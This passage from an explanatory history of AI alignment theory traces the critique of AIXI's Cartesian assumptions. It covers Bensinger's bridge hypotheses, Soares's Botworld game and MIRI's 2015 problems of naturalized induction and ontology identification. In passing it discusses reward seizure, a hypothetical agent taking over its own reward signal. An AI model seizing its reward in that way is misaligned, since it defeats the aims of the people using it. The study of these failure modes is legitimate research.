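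Bensinger described the extremes of the trade-off but gave no formula for it. If a reasoner accepts any bridge, however complicated, it can believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms are each linked to some elaborate experience. One that insists on the simplest possible bridge will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped like its own mental states.

Bridges can also connect a reasoner to its hardware. An AI that examined itself under a microscope might find transistors with positive and negative voltages, and would have to work out which voltage corresponded to a 1 in its data. In *The Problem with AIXI*, the last of the main posts, Bensinger argued that AIXI can't address such questions. It always identifies its experience with whatever an environment program prints, and no evidence can change that rule.

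The idea was older than its name. Wei Dai's program for AIXI's body had included code that read percepts from the machine's input ports, and Christiano had estimated the length of similar code at thousands of bits. A commenter on Bensinger's first post correctly pointed out that such a program already contains a bridge, a function that finds the machine in a simulated universe and reads its inputs. AIXI can also compare programs that read different ports. But the function covers only inputs. It doesn't specify that the machine computes AIXI's choices, which is the fact the anvil argument depends on.

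### What the series kept and what it let go

Bensinger treated the older objections as three symptoms of one fault, and gave each a new name.

| Bensinger's name | Where it came from | What he changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immortalism | The anvil argument | Self-destruction became one sign of a general inability to represent the agent's own death |
| Preference solipsism | The reward-seizure argument | Seizing the reward was no longer an error by AIXI, only a problem for the people trying to use it |
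| Non-self-improvement | Yudkowsky's remark that AIXI can't conceive of anything changing its computation | The remark now covered upgrades as well as damage |

He wrote that the first two symptoms were neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be Cartesian. As a result, it was harder to refute the central claim by showing that AIXI would survive, and reward seizure fell outside the definition of the problem. He also told readers not to dwell on the anvil, arguing that an agent's reasoning about death should follow from a general method for reasoning about changes to itself.

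In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a parent objected that young children also make fatal mistakes unless somebody watches them. Bensinger answered that if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one, his criticism would be "very wrong". He had shown drafts to three AIXI specialists and posted their replies anonymously. One found the dialogue far more thoughtful than most criticism of AIXI, but thought it would matter only once AIXI had become much more intelligent.

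Other readers asked whether anyone had already solved the problem. One candidate was a model by Orseau and Ring in which the environment is a Turing machine with a special tape for the agent. Muehlhauser asked Yudkowsky to explain, in Orseau and Ring's notation, what the model left unsolved. Yudkowsky replied that it was still basically Cartesian, because it treats the agent and the environment as two separate things even though the environment can modify the agent.

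The other candidate was updateless decision theory. A commenter called cousin_it argued that an agent using it would find its own transistors while proving what would follow from its possible choices, without a separate bridge hypothesis. Yudkowsky accepted that this might answer part of the question. But the theory didn't specify which universes to consider, how probable they were, how an agent could recognize a computation equivalent to its own, or how to reason with a model much smaller than the world.

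Cousin_it argued that the designers would have to write the agent's goal in terms of the most basic level of reality, and nobody knows what a paperclip looks like at that level. An agent that could locate itself in the world would still face this difficulty, the glider problem.

### A game that AIXItl cannot win

Later in 2014, Nate Soares of MIRI devised a concrete test of the objection in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots run their programs on machines that other robots can inspect. His robot, Rob, starts in the left of two squares, with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, is in the right square with cargo worth $100. The game lasts five steps, and Rob's score is the value of the cargo in the left square at the end.

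Omega will trade, but it can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl to find out whether Rob will keep the bargain. It therefore looks at the first eight registers of Rob's machine, and trades only if they contain a simple program that is plainly about to drop Rob's cargo. To win, Rob has to do the following:

1. Move right, so that Omega can inspect it.
2. Rewrite its registers to show the commitment.
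3. Drop its cargo while Omega drops the other.
4. Pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Carry it home.

Soares published a short program that does this. AIXItl cannot, no matter how large it is or how many times it plays, because it controls only its output register, and the rest of the machine must keep running AIXItl. Soares concluded that once agents are physical objects, AIXItl is not superior to every other agent with the same length and time limits. The earlier game in which an opponent measures waste heat comes from the same post and supports the same conclusion without an opponent that reads code.

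The game proves less than the anvil argument was meant to prove, because nothing in it damages AIXItl. But the game's conclusion follows from its rules and doesn't depend on how much weight the Solomonoff prior gives any program.

Alex Mennen objected that the short program won because its author knew the rules, not because it was free of Cartesian assumptions. Mennen argued that an agent that could rewrite itself but knew nothing about its environment would probably break itself before it learned enough to win. Another commenter suggested letting AIXItl propose a complete new program as its action. The machine would run that program and then restore AIXItl from a backup. The commenter conceded that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that a stricter Omega might forbid the backup. Soares thought some variant like this could probably work, but that researchers would do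 better to start from a model designed for studying self-modification.

Soares and his critics turned out to agree on the main point. He described his position as two fairly weak claims, that AIXI doesn't capture everything he wanted from a model of intelligence and that building general AI isn't just a matter of approximating AIXI more closely. One persistent critic accepted both. Another said the two of them had no real disagreement, because Hutter's optimality proof already assumed, roughly, that an agent can recover from its mistakes.

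The first critic had been defending a different claim, that Solomonoff's method could learn facts about the agent's hardware. Soares replied that his post didn't deny this, but he stood by an earlier statement that such an agent couldn't understand its environment interfering with its computations. He wrote that Solomonoff's method is ordinary Bayesian updating from a particular prior, and that he was asking whether that prior was the right one. The critic then tried to describe a program that simulated AIXI's whole machine, and noticed that AIXI's chosen action still came in from outside, as in Dai's program. The critic conceded, saying they had found the Cartesian boundary, but became uncertain again after rereading Hutter's introduction.

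### The two problems of 2015

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein included these questions in MIRI's research agenda. "Realistic World-Models" is the first of four topics on designing highly reliable agents, followed by decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. Value specification has a separate section, and reward seizure has no heading of its own.

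In January 2015, Soares published a report on the first topic, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. Bensinger's sequence page, *Naturalized Induction*, lists it as additional material after his own posts. Both problems in the report clearly grew out of earlier objections to AIXI. One is how an agent should infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. The other is how the agent can pursue goals in such a universe, which requires it to find the things its goals refer to.

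| Problem | Early source | Steps in between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naturalized induction | Yudkowsky's anvil comment on Overcoming Bias | "Non-Cartesian" in Muehlhauser's draft and proposal; Bensinger's posts; Soares's game |
| Ontology identification | De Blanc's ontological crises and Yudkowsky's glider problem | Muehlhauser's question about a changing ontology; the "user" in the reply to Karnofsky |

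Some readers thought the problems were less separate than they appear in the table. In a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, jimrandomh had argued that an agent whose utility function applies to a model of the world could find itself in that model. This would remove its difficulty in modeling itself and leave only the problem of defining the utility function. Soares kept both problems. When Wyeth and Hutter returned to AIXI's "commonly asserted failures" in 2025, they worked on the problem of the agent's place in its world.
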